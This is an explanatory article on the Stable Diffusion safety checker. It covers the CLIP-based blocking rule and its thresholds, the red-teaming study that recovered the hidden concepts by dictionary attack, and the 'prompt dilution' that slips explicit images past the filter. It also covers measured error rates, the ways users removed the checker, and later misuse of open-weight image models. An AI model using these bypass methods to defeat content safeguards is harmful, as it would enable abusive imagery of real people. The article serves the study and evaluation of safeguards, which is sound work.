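# The Stable Diffusion safety checker and the limits of filters on open weights

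## What is the safety checker, and how does it decide which images to block?

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from text descriptions, called prompts. Stability AI released it to the public in August 2022, together with researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway. The release included a safety checker, a separate program that examines each finished image and replaces it with a black one if it is too similar to any of 17 stored concepts, all of them sexual. Anyone could download the model and the checker and run both on their own computer, so the checker was an early example of a safeguard fully controlled by the people it applies to.

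### Text-to-image models and open weights

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to real pictures in steps and trained a neural network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the prompt to steer the result towards a picture that fits the words. All of this happens on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. According to Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, the training set contained 2.3 billion images from a dataset that the German non-profit LAION assembled from the web.

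In training, the network learns a long list of numbers called weights. A model has open weights when anyone can download these numbers, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Earlier image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney sat behind websites, as Boykis notes, so a user sent a prompt and received whatever the company chose to return. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced a 512-by-512-pixel picture in a few seconds, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Every step from prompt to saved file could run on a machine that Stability AI had no access to.

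### How CLIP compares pictures with words

The checker depends on CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that one can treat as a vector, or arrow, in a space of many dimensions. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence end up in one shared space and a program can measure how close they are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

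cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, according to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023). The survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes each training step as computing the similarity of every picture with every caption in a batch of N pairs, then changing the encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step covered about a billion combinations. After training, the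 encoders place a photograph of a cat close to the words "a photo of a cat".

This lets people use CLIP as a classifier for categories it wasn't trained to recognise. They compute embeddings for the names of the possible classes and pick the name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Stable Diffusion's pipeline, the code that runs the parts of the generator in order, uses CLIP's text encoder at the start to process the prompt and CLIP's image encoder at the end, inside the safety checker.

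### A late addition to the release

Stability AI let researchers apply for the model's weights from 10 August 2022 and released them to the public on 22 August. By the company's count, more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day when applications opened. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the main study of the checker, points out that the researchers' version had no safety checker and that the developers added one only three days before the public release.

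On 19 August, von Platen (2022), a developer of diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running image-generation models, submitted a change that added the checker to Stable Diffusion's own generation script. His previous draft ran the check after the script had saved the images, too late to affect the saved files. The new version ran the check first, so the script saved the checked images. Esser, who led the model's development with Robin Rombach, merged the change into the official code.

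Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the safety checker as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default in the overall software package". The company said it was meant to remove outputs that the model's user might not want, and that its parameters could be "readily adjusted". That makes it sound like a convenience for the user, similar to a search engine's safe-search setting, and the design suits that purpose better than it suits stopping a determined user.

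The checker's weights have their own Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), under the account of CompVis, a Munich research group. The weights were uploaded on 22 August, but the page had no model card, the standard description of what a model does, until 25 November. Until then, anyone who wanted to know how the checker worked had to read the code.

### The blocking rule

The rule itself is short. In an early copy of the diffusers file, Hugging Face's *safety checker*, it runs as follows:

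1. The pipeline finishes a picture and passes it to the checker.
2. CLIP's image encoder, in the version named ViT-L/14, turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The checker computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 20 stored ones. Three of these are special-care concepts, all for depictions of children, and 17 are blocked concepts.
4. Each special-care concept has a threshold. If the picture's similarity to any of the three exceeds its threshold, the checker sets a number called the adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0.
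5. For each blocked concept, the checker computes a score from the similarity, that concept's own threshold and the adjustment. If even one of the 17 scores is above 0, it sets every pixel to zero, which leaves a black picture.

The score in the last step is a single line of arithmetic:

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

The 20 stored embeddings came from CLIP's text encoder, which someone had run on short English phrases. The developers published the numbers and withheld the phrases, which Rando and colleagues later recovered. The same study lists the thresholds, and they lie remarkably close together:

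| Threshold | Equivalent angle | Blocked concepts | Special-care concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 79.6° | 1 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 79.0° | 9 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 77.9° | 5 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 77.3° | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to a blocked concept with a threshold of 0.19. Its score is 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005, and if the other 16 scores are also at or below zero, the user receives the picture. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the score becomes 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = +0.005, and the user receives a black square. At a similarity of 0.17, the picture would pass either way, since the adjustment would only raise its score from −0.02 to −0.01. A special-care match never blocks a picture by itself, so an ordinary photograph of a child at a birthday party should pass.

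A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, close to the 90 degrees at which similarity is zero, so even a blocked image is only weakly similar to the concept that blocked it. The thresholds span little more than two degrees, and the special-care adjustment moves the boundary by about 0.6 degrees. Small changes to an image can move it across the boundary.

CLIP's training requires a true image-text pair to score higher than the false pairs around it. This gives no fixed meaning to a value such as 0.19, so the low numbers are not a mistake in themselves, but somebody had to choose the cut-off points. A passage for Stable Diffusion's model card by Hugging Face contributor natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, mentions a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept. Neither that passage nor Stability AI's announcement explains how the values were chosen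 or gives an error rate for them.

The same passage misleadingly describes the checker as comparing the "class probability" of harmful concepts. The checker computes no probabilities and stores no harmless labels. Ordinary classification with CLIP picks the best match among the candidate labels. A picture of a swimmer might be somewhat similar to a label for nudity, but it would be classified as "a person swimming" if that label were a much closer match. The checker blacks out the picture if its similarity to any one blocked concept exceeds the threshold, even if a harmless description would fit it better.

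The checker rounds each score to three decimals before testing whether it is above zero, so a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 still passes. It also tests each of the 17 scores separately instead of adding them together, so it allows a picture just under the threshold for every blocked concept but blocks one that is slightly over the threshold for a single concept and far below the rest.

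The "readily adjusted" parameter in the file is the starting value of the adjustment. According to a comment next to it, a higher value gives a stronger filter but blocks more harmless pictures. When a picture matches a special-care concept, the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. If a developer raised the starting value to 0.05 to get a stricter filter, the adjustment would fall to 0.01 for these pictures, and the filter would check depictions of children less strictly than everything else. This problem does not arise at the default value of 0.

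The checker is stricter after a special-care match, according to both its code and the main text of the study by Rando and colleagues. The pseudocode in an appendix to the study appears to swap the two values of the adjustment, with 0 for a special-care match and 0.01 otherwise, which would make the checker more lenient towards pictures of children.

Copies of the file also differ in how they handle a flagged picture. The original blacks it out, in lines that Boykis quotes, and logs a warning that suggests another prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). In a modified copy under the copyright of Hugging Face (2023), the main function only returns a yes-or-no flag for each picture, so the surrounding program has to do any blocking. A second function in that copy, written for the model-exchange format ONNX, still blacks pictures out but skips the rounding, and could therefore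 block a picture that the main function would not flag. The thresholds and the adjustment still work as they did in 2022 in version 0.32.0 of diffusers, according to the file reproduced in a code walkthrough titled *safety checker*.

### What follows from the design

The developers needed only a list of phrases and a threshold for each to build the checker, and did not train it on examples of acceptable and unacceptable images. Other filters do use such examples, for instance by training a small layer on top of CLIP with labelled images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes CLIP's text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier from a description. On that view, the safety checker is 17 linear classifiers built from phrases, plus three more that control how strict the 17 are.

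The method takes little time or effort to set up, which probably helped because the safeguard arrived three days before the release. Adding a new concept would take one more phrase and one more threshold. But the checker inherits whatever associations CLIP picked up from its 400 million captions, including accidental ones, and no stage of building the checker would have exposed them. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, ran into this when a prompt about dolphins returned a black square. Her best explanation was that the picture's embedding had landed near one of the 17 concepts, but she could not tell which. The code computes all the scores and records which concepts matched, but it discards this record and returns only the images and their flags.

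The checker also makes one decision per image. It represents the whole image, including the people, background, lighting and style, as a single embedding of 768 numbers. It doesn't divide the image into regions, so it cannot blur one part and leave the rest, and an explicit detail shifts the embedding less in a crowded scene than in a close-up. The checker doesn't distinguish degrees of severity either, so scores of 0.001 and 0.1 have the same result.

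The checker does not consider the prompt when deciding whether to block an image. In the script that von Platen changed, it receives only the finished image and a resized copy for CLIP. It can therefore catch the sexual pictures that a model sometimes produces from innocent words, which a filter on the prompt's wording would miss. But the prompt might have helped it decide a borderline case either way. The checker also runs only after the complete picture exists in the memory of the user's own computer.

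## What did researchers find when they tested the filter?

In October 2022, Rando and colleagues, four researchers at ETH Zurich and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported their attempts to bypass the safety checker and find out what it blocks. They recovered the phrases that the developers had hidden, got explicit images past the checker, and found harmless images that it blacked out. They did not measure how often it made either mistake. Other researchers later did, and their results ranged from 94% accuracy on a simple set of images to 59% agreement with human judges on a mixed set of generated images.

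### Recovering the hidden concepts

The developers had published each concept as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, without the phrase behind it. Rando and colleagues compared these embeddings to password hashes, the scrambled versions that websites store instead of the passwords. A good hash function is very hard to reverse, but someone who has a hash can run likely passwords through the same function and look for a match. This is called a dictionary attack, and it works when the list of plausible inputs is short. The researchers guessed that the hidden inputs were short English phrases of the kind people put on blocklists, which narrowed the search a great deal.

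The attack is easier against CLIP embeddings than against password hashes. A password guess that is one letter off produces a hash no closer to the right one than any other wrong guess does. CLIP gives related phrases similar embeddings, so a near miss gets a high similarity score and the attacker can try related phrases next.

The researchers first had to identify which version of CLIP the checker used, which they learned from proposed code changes that the developers had never merged. They then ran the 10,000 most common English words, along with lists of profanities, body parts and large Reddit forums, through CLIP's text encoder. A cosine similarity of 1 with a stored embedding meant they had found the phrase behind it. Where no word matched exactly, they looked at the ten closest words and tried combinations by hand. The automated search took about a minute on one graphics card, of a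 type that cloud providers rent for less than a dollar.

This gave the researchers exact matches for 15 of the 17 blocked concepts and two of the three special-care concepts. Their best guesses for the other three had similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. After publication, they learned that LAION had the full list in a public repository that no other page linked to and that didn't mention Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed the matches and supplied the missing phrases. One of the close guesses described a naked person, but the original phrase referred to a child. LAION's list also had five special-care concepts instead of three, which the researchers could not explain.

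All 17 blocked concepts concern sex or nudity, which explained why the checker had let through every violent or gory image the researchers tried, including images of violence against children. A special-care match makes no difference for these images, because it only tightens the thresholds for the sexual concepts. Images of starvation and injury also passed, as did realistic pictures of public figures in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL-E at the time.

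The developers may never have meant to block any of this. But they called the program a safety checker and described its targets as "NSFW" (not safe for work), a label many people also apply to violence. An app developer who relied on that description could easily have expected broader protection.

### Prompt dilution

The checker blocked many straightforward requests for sexual images, but the researchers found that explicit images often passed when the prompt also asked for unrelated things. About half the images from one such prompt got through. The researchers called this technique prompt dilution, and it required no knowledge of the hidden phrases.

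This happens because the filter represents the whole image with a single embedding, so harmless detail moves that embedding away from the blocked concept even though the explicit content is still there.

A toy calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the effect. Let c be a blocked concept with a threshold of 0.19, and let a be the embedding of an explicit close-up whose similarity to c is 0.24. The checker blocks this image. Let b stand for background detail that has nothing to do with the concept, so that b is at right angles to both a and c. If all three vectors have length 1, an equal mixture of a and b, scaled back to length 1, is (a + b)/√2. Its similarity to the concept is

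(a · c + b · c) / √2 = (0.24 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.17

This is below 0.19, so the mixed image passes. The calculation is only a rough guide, because CLIP does not literally add up the parts of a picture and real backgrounds are rarely at exact right angles to a concept. Still, the thresholds leave little room, since a drop of about a fifth takes a similarity of 0.24 down to the cut-off.

Rando and colleagues suggested dividing each image into segments and checking them separately, or fine-tuning CLIP (training it further) to give explicit content more weight. They also noted that a filter on the prompt, which DALL-E had, would make this kind of evasion harder. Checking segments would remove the averaging but create more opportunities for false alarms. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments and these errors were independent, it would block nearly 10% of harmless images divided into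 ten segments.

The weakness extends beyond this checker and CLIP. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that much newer classifiers also miss explicit content when the context around it changes.

### Harmless images that the checker blocked

The researchers also found false positives, harmless images that the checker blocks. They asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blacked out 8 of 15. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. All the blocked pictures they show exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". Apparently CLIP had learned to associate Trump with these labels. The researchers also reproduce two abstract images, found by a Twitter user, that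 the checker matched to both a special-care concept and nudity.

These examples are good evidence that such associations exist, but they give little indication of how common they are. The authors found the Trump case by chance and wrote that they had not done an exhaustive evaluation. Even for that one prompt, 15 images are so few that a 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate runs from about 27% to 79%.

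### The dispute over secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the phrases. The model card passage by natolambert, which von Platen merged, described the concepts as "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". But when Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the researchers who had added the model to Hugging Face's library, they heard that the team wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit words. The developers also acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. In the discussion below natolambert's proposal, a user had asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detected besides nudity, so that people could tell whether it would miss something they wanted blocked or hide too much.

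The authors accepted that sparing users was a valid aim but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it. They cited a principle of computer security, which they traced to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret. They also warned that someone could reuse a filter with unreadable concepts for censorship, since users could not easily tell what it blocked. They similarly criticized OpenAI for describing DALL-E's filter in general terms without listing the blocked concepts.

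The evidence supports the authors on the first reason. Hiding the phrases delayed reverse-engineering by only about a minute of computing time, and prompt dilution worked without knowing them. Hiding them also kept app developers from learning that they needed a separate filter for violence. The second reason is more sensible, but a content warning above the list would have served the same purpose.

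Rando and colleagues ended with recommendations for both open and closed models:

- Developers should document their safety measures openly, so that outsiders can improve them and adapt them to their own applications.
- They should publish and regularly update an account of known limitations and failures, similar to the public databases of software vulnerabilities.
- Teams behind popular models should have a security policy and a contact to whom people can report problems.
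- Developers should release models in stages, so that a smaller group can find the weaknesses first.
- They should consider safety while designing the model instead of adding a patch at the end.

Stability AI released the model in stages, but the safety checker came out only three days before the public version, which left early users little time to find the checker's faults. The researchers expected that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably work much better than filtering the output, but they did not test this.

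### Measured error rates

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured how often three classifiers flag harmless images. The Stable Diffusion checker, which they call "CLIP-distance", flagged 131 of 11,685 images without people, or 1.1%. The other two, which their developers had trained on examples, flagged 10 and 1. Stable Diffusion's beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and at that volume a 1.1% error rate would wrongly block about 19,000 images daily.

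The team then tested the checker on photographs of people from two research datasets, GCC and MSCOCO. Human annotators had recorded how they perceived each person's gender and skin tone, and for GCC also age. The table gives the share of images that the checker flagged.

| Group | GCC | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| All images in the main comparison | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Women | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Men | 4.1% | 1.2% |
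| Lighter skin | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Darker skin | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Children (0–14) | 9.1% | no data |
| Young people (15–29) | 6.8% | no data |
| Adults (30–64) | 4.0% | no data |
| Seniors (65 and over) | 5.8% | no data |

The gender gap is small on GCC and practically absent on MSCOCO. One of the trained classifiers had a far larger gap, flagging 18.5% of the women in GCC and 0.7% of the men. The difference by skin tone appears in both datasets, but the rates for darker skin are based on only about 17 and 10 flagged images, and Leu and colleagues advise caution. They treated every photograph as harmless, but GCC comes from a loosely filtered web crawl, so some of its flagged images may have been borderline.

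Leu and colleagues' table shows that the checker flagged pictures of children most often, although their text says it flagged the 15–29 group most often. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. The researchers found it unclear why the rate was higher for children. The special-care rule, which deliberately makes the checker stricter with depictions of children, probably explains some of these false positives.

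To see which parts of an image caused the mistakes, the team masked random regions and recorded how the result changed. The checker had trouble with sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which neither of the other classifiers flagged in pictures showing only food. Leu and colleagues wrote that nobody had revealed the 17 concepts, so they could only guess that some of them stood for similar shapes. Rando and colleagues had published the list almost two years earlier, and it does include names of body parts. Even specialists auditing the checker lacked information that proper documentation would have given them.

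Whether such error rates are too high depends on the use. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) present a method for steering the model away from inappropriate images. They did not use the checker in their experiments because of its "high false positive rate", but they considered it suitable for warning users and keeping potentially inappropriate images off the screen.

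Leu and colleagues did not measure false negatives, the explicit images that a filter lets through, partly because collecting such images raises ethical problems. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) covers both kinds of error on a dataset with just two labels, safe and adult. The checker classified 94.0% of the images correctly. Two other classifiers, also not trained on this dataset, reached 97.4% and about 98%, so the checker did reasonably well on an easy test but worse than the alternatives.

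Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, set a harder one. They searched a web dataset and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for unsafe content, then labelled the results by hand. The "safe" images in their sexual category are therefore ones that came up in a search for sexual content, which makes them easy to confuse with the unsafe ones. The researchers scored the checker on this category only and reported its F1, a measure that combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

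F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. In the September 2025 revision, the checker scores 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. Most of the images in the category were unsafe, so by the study's counts, a filter that flagged every image would score about 0.82 on the real images and 0.76 on the generated ones. The checker was barely better than that on the real images and worse on the generated ones. F1 doesn't count harmless images correctly let through, so this comparison doesn't make the checker useless, but 0.727 is still a poor result for a program meant to examine generated images.

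The other classifiers also struggled. Across both sets, the checker's score of 0.785 was the second best of seven, behind GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and ahead of two specialised nudity detectors. Qu and colleagues found that the generated images the checker and those two detectors got wrong included many with nudity in a painterly style and many grids of small pictures. A grid may cause a problem similar to prompt dilution, since one embedding must represent all the pictures in it. The team confirmed in a separate experiment that both features reduce accuracy, but did not include the checker in it.

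### How much depends on the definition of unsafe

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgement before choosing one for their own experiments. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. The checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and an online service called the Moderation API on 89.2%. The study's definition of unsafe covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, so the checker would count as wrong whenever it passed a violent image with no sexual content, even though it wasn't designed to block such images.

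Leng and colleagues do not break the 59.0% down by category, but *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) gives the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the checker. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Without checker | With checker | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 65% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 22% |
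| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 11% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 4% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 22% |

The checker removed about two-thirds of the unsafe images in the sexual category and at most a quarter in any other. The smaller reductions probably come from images that also contained nudity, or from false alarms on images that happened to be unsafe. The overall reduction, about a fifth, greatly understates the checker's effect on sexual content and overstates its effect on most other categories.

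A broader definition therefore very likely explains part of the gap between 59.0% and 89.2%, but probably not all of it. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier covers the same five categories as the study by Leng and colleagues and still scored almost 16 points below the Moderation API. The classifier also did better than the checker on sexual content, the checker's own subject. Qu and colleagues give it an F1 of 0.815 on AI-generated images in that category, against 0.727 for the checker.

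## Why could anyone switch the filter off, and what did that change?

A more accurate classifier would have made fewer of these mistakes, but users could have removed it just as easily. The safety checker is a separate program that runs on the user's computer after the image is finished. The image model doesn't depend on it, so a pipeline without the checker generates the same images without blacking any out.

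The checker's error rate depends on CLIP, the 17 blocked concepts and their thresholds, but anyone who controls the computer it runs on can remove it. Even a perfect classifier would block explicit images only for people who kept it. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues examine how developers' choices affect the misuse of image and video generators. They think a separate filter can be worth shipping with an open model, but they concentrate on other safeguards because users can disable such a filter so easily.

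### Harmless reasons for removing it

Some people removed the checker for work unrelated to sexual images. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiology reports. Their model generates X-rays from written descriptions, and they used these images as extra training data for software that recognises lung and heart conditions. They disabled the checker because of its "high false-positive rate for medical prompts", but give no figure or explanation for this. With the checker on, some of the training images could have been black squares labelled as diseases.

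Hobbyists had similar trouble. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a forum user described training the model on photographs of a toy cat. When the user changed the prompt from the toy riding a bicycle to the toy flying a plane, the checker flagged one of the pictures, and the user disabled the checker. In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, Ventura reported that every prompt produced a black image, even the tutorial's example of an astronaut on a horse. Ventura removed the filter and called it "too aggressive". A reply pointed to a fault in some graphics cards that turns images entirely green. If that was the cause, the checker was judging corrupted images, and removing it would not have fixed them.

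Someone who makes many pictures can notice even a low error rate. Leu and colleagues found a 1.1% false-positive rate for images without people. If a user makes 200 such images and the errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that the filter will wrongly block at least one.

People who removed the checker to make abusive images had little reason to discuss it on a help forum, so these cases show that some people had good reasons to remove it, but not how common those reasons were.

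### From standard part to optional extra

Ventura and the owner of the toy cat both edited the code to remove the checker. Version 0.5.1 of the diffusers library added a supported option to load Stable Diffusion without it, so developers no longer had to edit the code. The announcement in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread for students of the machine-learning course fast.ai, came with a warning that the option was only for experiments and research, and that using it in a public service or demo might breach the model's licence.

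Later models left the checker out by default. Stable Diffusion 2 came out in November 2022, and on the 24th von Platen merged a change titled *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (2022) into its Hugging Face repository, without a description. When samulik asked *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, the answer was that the model's configuration did not include the checker and that developers could add it by hand. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a reply to several developers confirmed that the diffusers pipeline for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, also lacked the checker.

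Adding the checker by hand could go wrong. Another developer in samulik's thread followed the instructions, but got an empty result for plainly explicit images instead of a yes or a no. An old version of diffusers was the cause, and upgrading fixed it. Until then the checker was not running, and a program that only looked for a "yes" would have let everything through. The code in the SDXL thread returned the original pictures together with the flags by default, so a developer who expected black squares would have shown users the explicit images.

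Some people wanted the checker back as the default. On Hugging Face, a user named yekta asked the maker of another model to include it so that the model would work with the usual diffusers setup. The user wrote that this was unlikely to cause problems, since people could still deactivate the checker.

### What the licence requires

The fast.ai warning referred to CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the first version of Stable Diffusion. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. The licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model for free, but forbids certain uses, such as breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing people and spreading false information to hurt someone. It does not forbid making sexual images as such. Anyone who passes the model on, or offers it as an online service, must bind the next users to the same restrictions. Stability AI told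 users at the release that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility".

No clause in the licence mentions the safety checker or requires anyone to run it. The closest thing to a requirement is in the model card on Hugging Face, which describes the model as intended for use with the checker. The licence refers to the model card, but describing an intended use is weaker than forbidding other uses. A researcher who removed the checker to generate X-ray images probably didn't breach the licence by doing so. A public service without the checker would run a greater risk, because its customers might make images that the licence forbids.

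The licensors also reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But they could not restrict a copy remotely, because they had no access to the computers on which people ran the model. If someone made abusive images at home and showed them to nobody, the licensors would have no evidence to act on.

Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. This is right for private users, but the terms probably have some effect on companies that sell services built on the model, because they are easier to find and have more to lose.

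The licence's restrictions can also hinder legitimate users more than people making abusive images at home, who would probably never read them. Stanford HAI's *Could Stable Diffusion Solve a Gap in Medical Imaging Data?* (2022) points out that the licence rules out medical advice and the interpretation of medical results. It was therefore unclear whether medical researchers could legally use the X-ray model even if it worked perfectly, and a hospital's lawyers would take that clause seriously.

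### The case for a filter that users can remove

The checker is still useful to people who don't want to defeat it, even though they could. Hugging Face warns in the diffusers documentation that Stable Diffusion may produce nudity or violence unexpectedly. The conference newsletter CVPR Daily gives the example of the prompt "Asian woman", which might lead to a blocked image and leave the user wondering why. If the hidden picture was explicit, many people would still prefer the black square, especially at work or with a child in the room.

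The checker is also useful to people who build services for others:

- The developer m1guelpf published a packaged version of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the method for steering the model away from inappropriate images. He told other developers that the original filter was still there as a backup, so that the worst result would be a black square.
- In May 2024, rickstaa (2024) added the checker to software for running image models and switched it on by default.
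- In *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array but does not black out images*, a developer asked for a middle way between blocking and no check at all. An app could then hide a flagged picture behind a warning that the user clicks away, as Reddit does.

The builder of such a service can remove the checker but visitors cannot, which is reasonable when the builder is acting in good faith. Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines* list "encouraging safety in deployment" among the project's safety measures, and the publisher of a free software library can do little more than encourage it.

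It is harder to say whether a removable filter also reduces deliberate misuse. Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect barriers can do a lot of good, partly because many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Yet they conclude that Stable Diffusion's classifier, licence and beta testing together offered "no substantial barrier to misuse".

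These two positions are compatible. A barrier works to the extent that getting past it takes effort, and changing a setting takes almost none. One person can also remove the checker for others by publishing a tool without it. Teaching a model to draw something it never learned takes suitable images, computing time and some skill, although others can then download the result.

### When the filter runs on someone else's computer

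A hosting company such as Replicate, which runs AI models for customers over the internet, can keep the same kind of filter on its own servers, where visitors can't access the code. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company keeps a safety checker on when people use SDXL, Flux (a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs), or fine-tuned versions of either through its website.

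Replicate lets customers who use its API, the interface for other companies' software, switch the checker off because it sometimes flags safe images and customers may prefer their own filter. Casual visitors don't have this option, so the host decides who can disable the checker. A developer who disables it becomes responsible for filtering, and people who use that developer's app may not know whether anything has replaced the checker.

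Replicate says its filter covers nudity, violence and "other unsafe content". The original checker covers only sexual concepts, so Replicate either runs a broader filter or overstates what its filter covers.

Controlling the server is of little use if the company doesn't want to filter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had deliberately allowed its Grok image and video generator to make explicit material. From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of others into sexualised images without their consent, and they didn't have to remove anything from the model to do it. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 such images in an hour. xAI could, however, change the rules for every user at once, whereas Stability AI could not recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

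### What is known about misuse

Misuse of Stable Diffusion began before the safety checker reached the public. The model leaked before its release, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it, according to the trade publication ActuIA. The researchers' version had no checker then, so these users probably had no filter to remove.

The modified versions that followed seem to have mattered more. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September 2022, could teach a model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues report that early sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion mostly showed celebrities, and that DreamBooth and similar tools extended the danger to anyone with a few pictures online. Other people fine-tuned the model on explicit images and built simple apps around the resulting versions.

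The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that by November 2025, modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also found that people had fine-tuned many open models specifically to do harm or to disable safeguards.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technology behind non-consensual intimate images, which it divides into 11 categories, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors. It reports that people have made tens of thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux to produce such images, mostly of women. It also lists closed models from xAI, Google and OpenAI among the misused tools. The safety checker is a small component of one category,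 and someone who uses a ready-made "nudifier" app never has to deal with it.

The scale of the harm is uncertain. In the next edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that the misuse of AI for intimate images is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those figures cover both open and closed models and also include material such as grooming guides.

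The best evidence on developers' choices comes from Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned models and the images they make with them. Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit material there for three generations of Stable Diffusion. The row on the checker comes from the release history above.

| | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker in the standard pipeline | Yes | No | No |
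| Adult content filtered from training data | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Search results for explicit images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Explicit fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models per non-explicit model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Kamachee and colleagues use these numbers to argue for filtering the training data, but the numbers are also evidence about the checker. Stable Diffusion 2, the generation with the least explicit use, had no checker by default, while the generation that shipped with one has more than a thousand times as many explicit search results. The safety checker therefore wasn't what kept people from using Stable Diffusion 2 for explicit images.

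The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because people built far fewer models of any kind on Stable Diffusion 2. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-explicit models for Stable Diffusion 1 and about 900 for Stable Diffusion 2. Explicit models fell from about a third of the total to about a sixth. The filtering may have caused some of Stable Diffusion 2's general unpopularity, since forum users complained that it could not produce explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

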